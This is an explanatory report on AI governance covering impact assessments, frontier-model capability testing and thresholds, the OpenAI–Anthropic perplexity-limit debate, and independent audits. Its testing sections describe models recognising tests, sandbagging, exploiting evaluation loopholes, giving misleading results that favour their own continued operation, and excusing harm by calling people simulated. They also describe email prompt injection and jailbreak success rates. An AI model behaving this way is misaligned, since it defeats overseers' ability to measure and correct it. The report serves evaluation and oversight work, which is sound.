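Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. According to a 2025 account by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, an early version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often, and the developers reweighted the training data to correct this. The city abandoned the model after a live pilot in 2023, in which it showed bias against other groups, including women and Dutch nationals, and performed no better than caseworkers.

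### UNESCO's two assessments

UNESCO's Recommendation asks member states to introduce frameworks for assessing the effects of AI, and UNESCO published two tools for this purpose in 2023. One of them, the ethical impact assessment, is for evaluating a single system. UNESCO designed it mainly for public officials who buy AI, though developers can use it too. Its first part covers the system's purpose, whether AI is a proportionate solution, who is responsible and whom to consult. In the second part, users consider each of the Recommendation's principles, such as fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight, and describe what harm could occur under it and how the organisation would prevent that harm.

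The city in the welfare example could use UNESCO's assessment instead of HUDERIA and would probably find many of the same problems. UNESCO's assessment is more convenient for a buyer because it includes a ready-made questionnaire, while HUDERIA focuses more on democracy and the rule of law.

The readiness assessment examines a whole country. A national team gathers statistics and consults experts on the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. The team then recommends reforms. By 2025, UNESCO counted more than 70 countries that had completed the assessment or were working on it. This shows wide interest among governments, but a country could complete the assessment without anyone examining the individual systems it uses, such as models in its welfare offices.

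### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU is the only one of the three to impose a direct legal duty on organisations that use AI. Article 27 of the AI Act applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It would cover a bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants, and almost certainly the city in the welfare example.

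Before first using a high-risk system, these deployers must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often. They must identify the people it is likely to affect and the specific risks to them, and describe the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. If any of this changes, they must update the assessment. They report the results to a national authority but do not need its approval.

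Article 27 has no rating scale and no level of risk at which the deployer must stop. The European Commission was preparing guidelines with a template, according to a document from the Council of the European Union.

| Assessment | Subject | Who carries it out | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | One AI system | Public bodies or companies | Voluntary |
| UNESCO ethical impact assessment | One AI system | Mainly public bodies that buy AI | Voluntary |
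| UNESCO readiness assessment | A country | Governments, with UNESCO | Voluntary |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | One high-risk AI system in a particular use | Public bodies and some companies | Legal duty from 2 December 2027 |

The original start date was 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary of the amending regulation, gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by digital rights groups, points out that systems already on the market before then may avoid the duties unless someone substantially modifies them. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply. The welfare city could therefore buy its model in 2027 and use it for more than two years before the EU required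 an assessment.

The amendments also let deployers refer to relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data. This can save a city from answering the same question twice. But EDRi fears that some deployers will declare the data protection assessment sufficient and skip the rest. It believes most organisations concentrate on data security in these assessments, although a good one should consider all rights. A city that relied on a security-focused assessment would study the possible data leak, which has the lowest total in the table above, and could miss the stopped payments.

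### How assessments fail

A case from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions shows several common faults. The department uses machine learning to choose which requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, to check for fraud. In December 2024, The Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained under freedom of information law. The analysis dated from February 2024, when the department was already using the model on real claims. It found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet analysed race, sex or religion.

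The department replied that a member of staff always makes the final decision. This is a partial defence. A caseworker can prevent a wrongful refusal, but the person still has to go through the check, and caseworkers may come to trust the model too much. The Council of Europe warns in HUDERIA of an "illusory" sense of human oversight where a system performs most of the task.

The first problem was the timing of the assessment. Once an organisation has signed a contract and trained its staff, it has strong reasons to manage a bad result rather than abandon the system. An outsider can check whether the assessment came early enough by comparing its date with those of the tender and the launch. In the welfare example, the city should test for unequal flagging before it agrees to buy the model.

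The department also assessed its own system. A buyer working alone may know too little about the model, and a developer may know too little about the people it affects. Neither is likely to know what a stopped payment means for a particular family. HUDERIA makes consulting affected people optional, and Article 27 does not require it. A list of the groups consulted and the design changes that followed would be useful evidence.

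Outsiders learned of the British results only through a legal request. HUDERIA suggests that organisations publish their findings and plans, but does not require it. EU rules require public bodies to enter a summary of their assessment in an EU database, but entries on policing and migration are not public. A summary may also leave out the error rates needed to check its conclusions.

Even a careful assessment goes out of date when the model changes, or when the city starts using the model to decide how much benefit to pay. If the only published version predates such a change, the organisation has probably either not reviewed the assessment or not published the review.

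Defenders of HUDERIA answer the complaint about paperwork by noting that low-risk systems can leave the process early. Critics also call the scores crude. Leslie and colleagues acknowledge the long-standing criticism of risk matrices and treat the totals as provisional, to be corrected later with help from affected people. This is a reasonable answer if those people are consulted, but the approved version lets organisations skip the consultation.

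Amsterdam's decision is better evidence for the method, because testing and a pilot led the city to give up a system it had wanted. But Amsterdam is a large city that had the resources for years of work. According to Digital Watch, Jordi Ascensi-Sala argued at EuroDIG 2025, a European forum on internet governance, that practical tools and shared knowledge libraries would make HUDERIA usable for small companies and municipalities. The April 2026 edition still listed the materials on consulting affected people as "to be developed".

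## Testing models and setting limits on capability

An impact assessment starts from a known use, such as checking welfare claims, but the developer of a frontier model cannot do this because customers will use the model in thousands of ways and a few will try to misuse it. International texts therefore call for the developer to test what the model can do, and to decide in advance which results would be unacceptable.

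### From threat model to release decision

The procedure starts with a threat model, continues through capability evaluation, red-teaming, thresholds and safeguards, and ends with a decision on release. Company policies follow much the same order. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that developers promise to evaluate their models against capability thresholds, add safeguards as a model approaches one, and halt development or deployment if the safeguards are insufficient. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds that evaluation should continue throughout a model's life.

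Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes and runs software. Its staff first build a threat model, which sets out who could use the model to cause severe harm, how they could do it, and what stops them today. They decide the most worrying case is a criminal group that has money but no specialists and wants to disrupt hospital computers. At present the group would have to recruit skilled people, so the tests should show whether the model could replace them. A threat the staff overlook at this stage will probably go untested.

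The developer begins the capability evaluation with automated tasks, which are cheap and quick to repeat. It uses a version of the model without safeguards, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. It then runs an uplift study, which measures how much the model adds to a person's abilities. Eighty volunteers with no security training attempt an exercise on a closed practice network, half with the model and half with only ordinary internet access. Twelve of the 40 with the model finish (30%), compared with four of the other 40 (10%). The difference is 20 percentage points, but with so few volunteers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37 points.

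*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists uplift studies, paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, among its priorities for biological and chemical security. The document came out of a May 2026 meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It reports that AI has surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse. A high benchmark score shows knowledge, but a novice with that knowledge may still fail at the practical work. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, but they can test whether AI helps novices do that work, which a written test cannot.

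Red-teamers look for dangerous behaviour that the planned tests missed. Later they return to attack the safeguards.

The developer then compares its results with a threshold it set beforehand. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the share of novices who finish the exercise. The measured share tripled, so the model has crossed it. But the low end of the confidence interval would fall short of doubling, and a developer eager to release the model might use that to argue that the threshold hasn't been crossed. The rule should therefore specify in advance how to treat uncertainty. A cautious developer would count the threshold as crossed unless the results clearly show otherwise.

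Some developers also set an alert below the real threshold to leave time to prepare safeguards. In 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*.

The safeguards in the example could include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, adding filters that block them, and checking who opens an account. The developer also needs to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any filters. Once these protections are in place, the red-teamers try to get around them, and a senior manager decides whether to release the model, restrict it to selected customers, delay it or stop it.

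Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them, and users can remove many safeguards by retraining the model. Casper and Mindermann therefore recommend testing these models more strictly, by checking for worst-case misuse before release, including after deliberately retraining them to cause harm.

### What the Seoul commitments ask

Sixteen companies initially agreed to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced. They included Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government had added more companies to the list by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

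The commitments ask a company to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it adequately mitigates them. For these thresholds, the company should:

- assess whether a model has breached them, and monitor how close it is;
- define them with input from trusted actors, including its home government as appropriate;
- align them with international agreements that its home government has joined;
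- explain how it chose them, with specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk.

The company must also describe how it will keep risks within the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. It may develop or deploy the model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

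A model that crosses a capability level is therefore not automatically banned. The model in the example could still go on sale if its developer judged that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. That judgment depends heavily on the second round of red-teaming.

The text sets no numerical thresholds. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted, for example, that OpenAI described its capability thresholds in words, as things a model might help someone do. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It shared its list of capabilities of concern only with selected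 organisations. There is a good reason to keep such a list private, but doing so prevents the public from checking the result.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that ministers from 27 countries agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological or chemical weapons. The agreement did not set the thresholds. Shared thresholds would remove a company's incentive to set its own just above the capabilities of its next model.

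An outsider can check some of this from published documents. The framework should predate the release it governs, and each threshold should be specific enough that a test result could show it had been crossed. A threshold such as "meaningfully increases risk" is of little use unless the company also specifies how it will measure the increase. The commitments let companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so old versions of a framework are worth keeping. A company should give a particularly good explanation if it raises a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one.

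### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the red-teamers in the example make 300 attempts to get the finished model to help with an attack, and it refuses every time. If the real failure rate is p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. If people make a million requests of this kind a day, the result is compatible with as many as 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 runs cannot show that.

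Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million runs without a failure. That may be feasible for automated tests, which a computer can run and grade, but it is impossible for skilled human testers. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but three hundred rewordings of one request may amount to little more than a single test. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful when someone is deliberately attacking the model. An attacker keeps trying until something works and can then pass the method on to others, so a failure rate of one in a thousand on ordinary requests may rise to nearly 100% for people who know the method.

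For this reason, the bound is more useful for accidental failures than for deliberate misuse. A red-teaming report should also describe the testers' skills, their access to the model and how long they worked before their first success. A result of no failures in 300 attempts is much weaker evidence if the testers had only one afternoon.

### When a model recognises a test

A more serious difficulty arises if a model can tell that it is in a test. Suppose it does so in a share r of the runs and always behaves well when it does. Only n(1 − r) of the runs then provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper bound becomes:

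3 / (n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 90% of the 300 runs as tests, only the other 30 count. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 1% to 10%, or up to 100,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. If it recognises all of them, the test sets no upper bound, and adding runs does not help.

Testers rarely know how often a model recognises that it is being tested. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about this, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. In a capability evaluation, a model that recognises the test may sandbag, or perform below its real ability, and so stay under a threshold that it ought to cross.

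In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The UN scientific panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 said that leading systems were increasingly able to recognise test environments and produce misleading results that favour their own continued operation. Casper and Mindermann call such behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and want evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

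*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in October, describes a test the institute ran in July. In the test, a model often justified harmful actions with the unfounded claim that the people affected were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of a fault despite that claim.

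That advice rightly gives bad behaviour in a test more weight than good behaviour. A model that behaves well in a test it recognises may not do so in real use. Bad behaviour shows at least that the model is capable of it, and a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

Developers have partial remedies, though none measures r directly. They can build tests from records of real tasks, with personal data removed, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. They can also train a copy of the model on the dangerous task. If the copy's score jumps, that would suggest the original model had been holding back. Monitoring after release provides evidence from real use, but some harm may already have occurred by then.

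### Tests that become too easy

Even an accurate test result can be uninformative if the model completes nearly every task, because the developer learns only that the model is at least as capable as the hardest task requires, not how much more it can do.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in its original measure took people eight hours or less. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

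Harder tasks take longer to design, and evaluators have to pay experts for days of work to measure how long people need for each one. If a task takes a person a week, 300 independent runs may be impractical. Evaluators then have fewer runs to rely on as a model becomes more capable, which makes it harder to rule out that it has crossed a threshold.

Casper and Mindermann report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify this oversight. An AI grader that misses the same faults as the model it grades would repeatedly report no problems. Human reviewers can re-grade a random sample of the results, and the developer should publish how often the reviewers disagreed with the AI grader.

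### Testing the system people actually use

A model seldom causes harm on its own. A customer may connect the developer's model to an email account and a payment system and let it work unsupervised for hours. Hidden instructions in an email could then make it send money to a stranger. Testing the model's answers to typed questions would not reveal this risk.

The UN panel's report gives a reason to test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users. In healthcare, general-purpose AI's ability to organise information can reduce the time that staff spend on paperwork. People also consult the same systems about their symptoms, where an error can have serious consequences. The panel reports that one in four chatbot conversations may concern health or wellness. It writes that "capability does not equal appropriateness" and warns against deploying systems without monitoring and evaluation,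 particularly in unregulated fields.

Developers cannot test every combination of tools and users, so deployers have to do some of the testing. A hospital, for example, would need to test the model with its own record system, staff and patients, and repeat the tests when the developer updates the model or the hospital connects a new tool. Developers can help by stating which tools were available in their tests. If a developer tested a model without internet access and a customer connects it to the internet, the earlier results are only weak evidence that the model is safe to use that way.

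The research programme in the Singapore Consensus has a chapter on risk assessment, which covers evaluating systems, assessing their safety, predicting their effects on society, loss of control, and secure testing facilities. For AI agents, Casper and Mindermann prioritise closing the gap between reliability in tests and in the real world, and red-teaming several agents together. Two agents that each behave well alone may still cause problems when they exchange instructions.

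Most countries cannot test the most capable models. The UN panel found that many advanced economies also lack the technical expertise to do so, and that institutions for independent assessment are still "embryonic".

### Joint tests by government institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes is partly an attempt to share that expertise. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* records that ten countries and the EU agreed to found it at the Seoul summit. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which is fairly accurate because the network does not approve models.

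Experts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore carried out the first joint exercise in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising or answering questions from a given text. The main purpose was to find out whether different institutes could run the same test and get comparable results. Small differences in method affected the scores.

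Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round safeguards. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

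The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, so a developer that tests only in English has weak grounds for claiming that its model is safe in Kenya or Malaysia. The AI grader's reliability also varied, so differences between languages in automatically graded tests may partly reflect the grader. The participants concluded that translations need to fit the local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions.

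A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity. The participants focused on methodological problems and did not aim to rank the models.

These exercises are useful for standardising tests, especially in languages that developers neglect, but much less useful for assessing the risk from the newest models. The first two tested models that were already public, so their results could not have delayed a release.

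### What a threshold should measure

A threshold can be based on the amount of computation used in training, how well a model predicts text, its results in capability tests, or the probability of harm. Later items in this list are closer to what the public cares about but harder to measure.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider the probability of harm the most principled basis for setting limits. Such a threshold might allow the probability that criminals use AI to cause a given amount of damage to rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. Because these probabilities are so hard to estimate, Koessler et al. recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

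Suppose 200 criminal groups a year attempt a major attack, each with a 0.01% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. If a model raises each group's chance to 0.015%, that chance rises to about 3%. A threshold of half a percentage point on the increase would forbid the release, but no uplift study with 80 volunteers could detect a change of 0.005 percentage points per group, and the number of groups is also a guess.

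Capability thresholds are easier to test, but a test score has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so a rise from 80 to 85 could be trivial or enormous. This complicates the Seoul commitments, which call for companies to monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold.

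Computation is much easier to measure than capability, and some laws use it to set thresholds. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. A threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered those models.

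The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) concludes that different thresholds should use different measures, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. It also warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

#### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Evaluators give the trained model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average is usually expressed as a logarithm, called log-perplexity or loss:

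L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are those probabilities. A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

Pachocki put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to average probabilities of roughly 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

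The main argument for measuring loss is that capability evaluations cover only what their designers thought to test, while a fall in loss can warn that unforeseen abilities may be coming. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit to not crossing one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

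The question is urgent because pretraining loss has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one.

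Some caution about the data is justified. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase and acknowledges that the sample is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. The blog's author doubts this but considers it possible.

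#### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from feedback on tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on a capability index, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give the figures:

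| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's own curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so a limit on loss would have reflected hardly any of the progress between them.

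Kaplan also argues that a developer could avoid the limit, with almost no downside, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

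Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. A common limit of 0.80 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this if both companies used the same text.

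Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki also asked for measurements other than loss, so the two proposals are closer than the dispute suggests. The evidence favours Kaplan on what should decide whether a developer must stop, because loss alone ranks some models in the wrong order. Loss still has an advantage as an early alarm, because a developer knows it before reinforcement learning begins. A sharp fall could trigger extra tests and stronger safeguards while the model is still unfinished.

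Either scheme would need figures that outsiders can trust. Each company calculates its models' loss on data it chooses, and only OpenAI can repeat a measurement made on OpenAI's private code. A shared limit would require a common set of texts that no developer had used in training, and someone other than the developers to keep the texts secret and run the test.

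## Independent audits

Companies publish most of what outsiders know about their AI systems, including safety test results. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a frontier safety framework, more than twice as many as a year earlier. In a summary of that work, also titled *Second key update* (2025), Australia's Department of Industry calls such commitments "difficult to verify externally". Independent audits can help verify them, but people use "audit" to mean several quite different things.

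### Management, models and systems in use

A management audit examines whether a company has assigned responsibility, assessed risks, kept records and acted on problems. An auditor can establish that a bank has a procedure for testing its loan model and followed it in the cases sampled, but not that the model treats applicants fairly, because the auditor may never run it. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international standard for this kind of audit.

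A model audit tests the model itself against a threshold or a claim by its developer. It might confirm that a model refuses nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks, at least under the settings tested. It shows little about how well the developer guards the model's weights. Under the Hiroshima code, developers should combine their own tests with independent external ones, and under the Seoul commitments, companies should consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate".

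Auditors who examine a system in a particular use look at the model, its data, its settings, the staff who work with it and the people it affects. In the welfare example, they would compare how often the city investigates immigrants and other recipients, and how many of those investigations find fraud. The findings would not apply to a city with different caseworkers. UNESCO's Recommendation calls for audit mechanisms that would cover such systems, and the OECD's due diligence guidance suggests periodic reviews, which a company's own staff may carry out.

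Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the most important thing to audit at a frontier developer is the company as a whole. An auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. Staff may be using a stronger internal model with wider permissions than the public chatbot, or the developer may relax a filter a week after the test. A model that behaves well in conversation may cause harm once a customer connects it to other software. A company may also protect its product well but store the model's weights carelessly.

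### The auditor's steps

Suppose the developer in the hospital example claims that its filters block at least 99% of requests for help attacking hospital computers, and hires an auditor to check.

The developer and the auditor first agree on the criteria: which version of the model the audit covers, what counts as a blocked request, and what result would disprove the claim being tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming results on tests that the developer picked. The auditor should also keep the exact test requests secret so that the developer can't tune the filters to them. It makes sense to settle the fee and the right to publish before anyone knows the result.

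The auditor then secures access. The company may have good reasons to protect its trade secrets and security details, but this need not prevent an audit. For example, a few members of the audit team can read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

During testing, the auditor attacks the filters, reads internal records and interviews staff. The auditor also checks that the model under test is the one customers use, a step that is easily neglected. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this by comparing statistical signatures of the two models' outputs.

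The audit report should state the audit's scope, its conclusions, the reasons for them and how much confidence they deserve. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. Its board can receive the full report and the public a redacted version, though the public would have nothing to check if the failure rate were redacted.

Auditors follow up by checking whether the company fixed the problems and by withdrawing conclusions that no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, so that it lapses if, for example, the developer replaces a filter. Without such conditions, a company could keep quoting a favourable report long after changing the product. Outsiders can at least compare the version and date in the report with those of the current model.

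### What each level of access allows

An auditor who can only query a model can check claims about how it responds. Bengio and colleagues found from developers' reported figures that attackers with ten tries could get hidden instructions past a model's safeguards about half the time. An outside tester could repeat such a measurement through an ordinary customer account. The tester learns more if the developer also gives access to several versions of the model, its written reasoning and a copy with the filters off. But the tester cannot tell from queries whether the developer left bad results out of its published report.

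Internal records can. They allow an auditor to check whether the company ran the tests it reported, who approved the release, and whether anyone objected. The auditor will usually have time for only a sample. Suppose a developer ran 200 evaluations and misreported 10 of them. If the auditor repeats 20 chosen at random, the probability of missing all 10 is:

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

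So the audit would probably uncover the problem. But if the developer had falsified only one crucial result, the auditor would miss it 90% of the time. Random samples are better at detecting widespread carelessness than a single falsified result. If the developer chooses the sample, the audit may detect neither.

With access to a model's weights and training data, an auditor can check its internal computations for signs that it is performing below its ability during tests. The auditor can also retrain a copy to bring out hidden abilities, and search the training data for the test questions, since their presence would make a high score meaningless. This access does not show whether managers would delay a profitable release, so the auditor still needs the records and interviews.

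Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system; a few internal documents | Some errors, mainly about one system | Early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals; logs, decision records and interviews | More errors, including in company practice | Expected by mid-2026 |
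| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; extensive monitoring | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full picture of systems, hardware and governance | Any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

At the two levels that were achievable, the auditor still depends a good deal on the company's honesty. Such an audit may be acceptable to a customer choosing a writing assistant, but it only weakly supports a claim that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon.

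### An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

A management audit can be narrow. In a two-page *Certificate of Registration* (2025), the American certification firm Schellman confirms that Snowflake, a company that sells cloud data and AI services, runs an AI management system that conforms to the standard. The scope is "limited to" the system that supports Snowflake's AI Data Cloud Services, in Snowflake's roles as an AI developer and as a provider of AI products and services. The certificate lists only one location, an office in Menlo Park, California.

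Schellman finished the audit on 21 April 2025 and made its decision two days later. The certificate is valid until 22 April 2028, on condition that Snowflake completes a satisfactory surveillance audit each year.

The scope also refers to a statement of applicability, in which a company lists the controls it applies and justifies those it leaves out. This statement matters because the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", as Google Cloud acknowledges in *ISO/IEC 42001*. The certificate does not include the statement, so a customer who wants to know which controls Snowflake chose has to request it.

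The certificate does not identify a model or include test results. Schellman disclaims all warranties, warns that these audits are not designed to detect or prevent crime, and does not authorise Snowflake to label products based on the certificate. Certifiers also limit their claims outside AI. EY CertifyPoint (2023), in an energy management certificate for Google, gives no assurance about the organisation's performance, because certifiers examine only samples.

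Certificates vary widely in scope. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one in 2024 that covered four named services. A-LIGN (2025), another certifier, included language models from other companies in its certificate for Automation Anywhere, a maker of automation software. That certificate covers how Automation Anywhere manages those models, not the companies that trained them.

It can be hard to find out what a frontier developer's certificate covers. Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman had certified its AI management system, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date and no scope. CEPA, a policy institute, counts OpenAI among the certified companies, yet OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists security and privacy audits and does not mention ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers should therefore ask for the certificate itself and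 preferably the audit report. Microsoft, for example, makes the audit report for its 365 Copilot assistant available.

### Who checks the certifiers

Private firms, not ISO, issue certificates, and national accreditation bodies assess those firms. When Schellman certified Snowflake, the published rules for certifiers were the general ones for management systems in ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO (2025) added requirements specific to AI in ISO/IEC 42006.

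Most of the new standard concerns the competence of certifiers' staff, the steps of certification and the time an audit should take. It also has rules to stop certifiers from auditing their own work. A certifier may not certify a client under ISO/IEC 42001 if it also advises that client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carries out the client's internal audits, whatever they are called. It may teach public courses and point out where a client could improve, so long as it does not recommend a specific solution. It must also have insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

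Certifiers must define what their staff need to know for each part of the job, from choosing the audit team to making the final decision. According to ISO's final draft, this includes AI methods and tools, the relevant law and the client's line of business. The team as a whole needs all of this knowledge, though no single member does. A team auditing a hospital's image recognition system would need to understand both the technology and its medical use.

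These rules should make certification more consistent, but each certifier still decides how deeply its own auditors need to know the subject. Clients also still choose and pay their certifiers, which gives certifiers some reason to avoid becoming known as the strictest in the market.

### When the EU code requires outside evaluators

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model that could pose systemic risks, meaning severe risks on a large scale. These evaluations are in addition to the developer's own tests. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and adequate information security.

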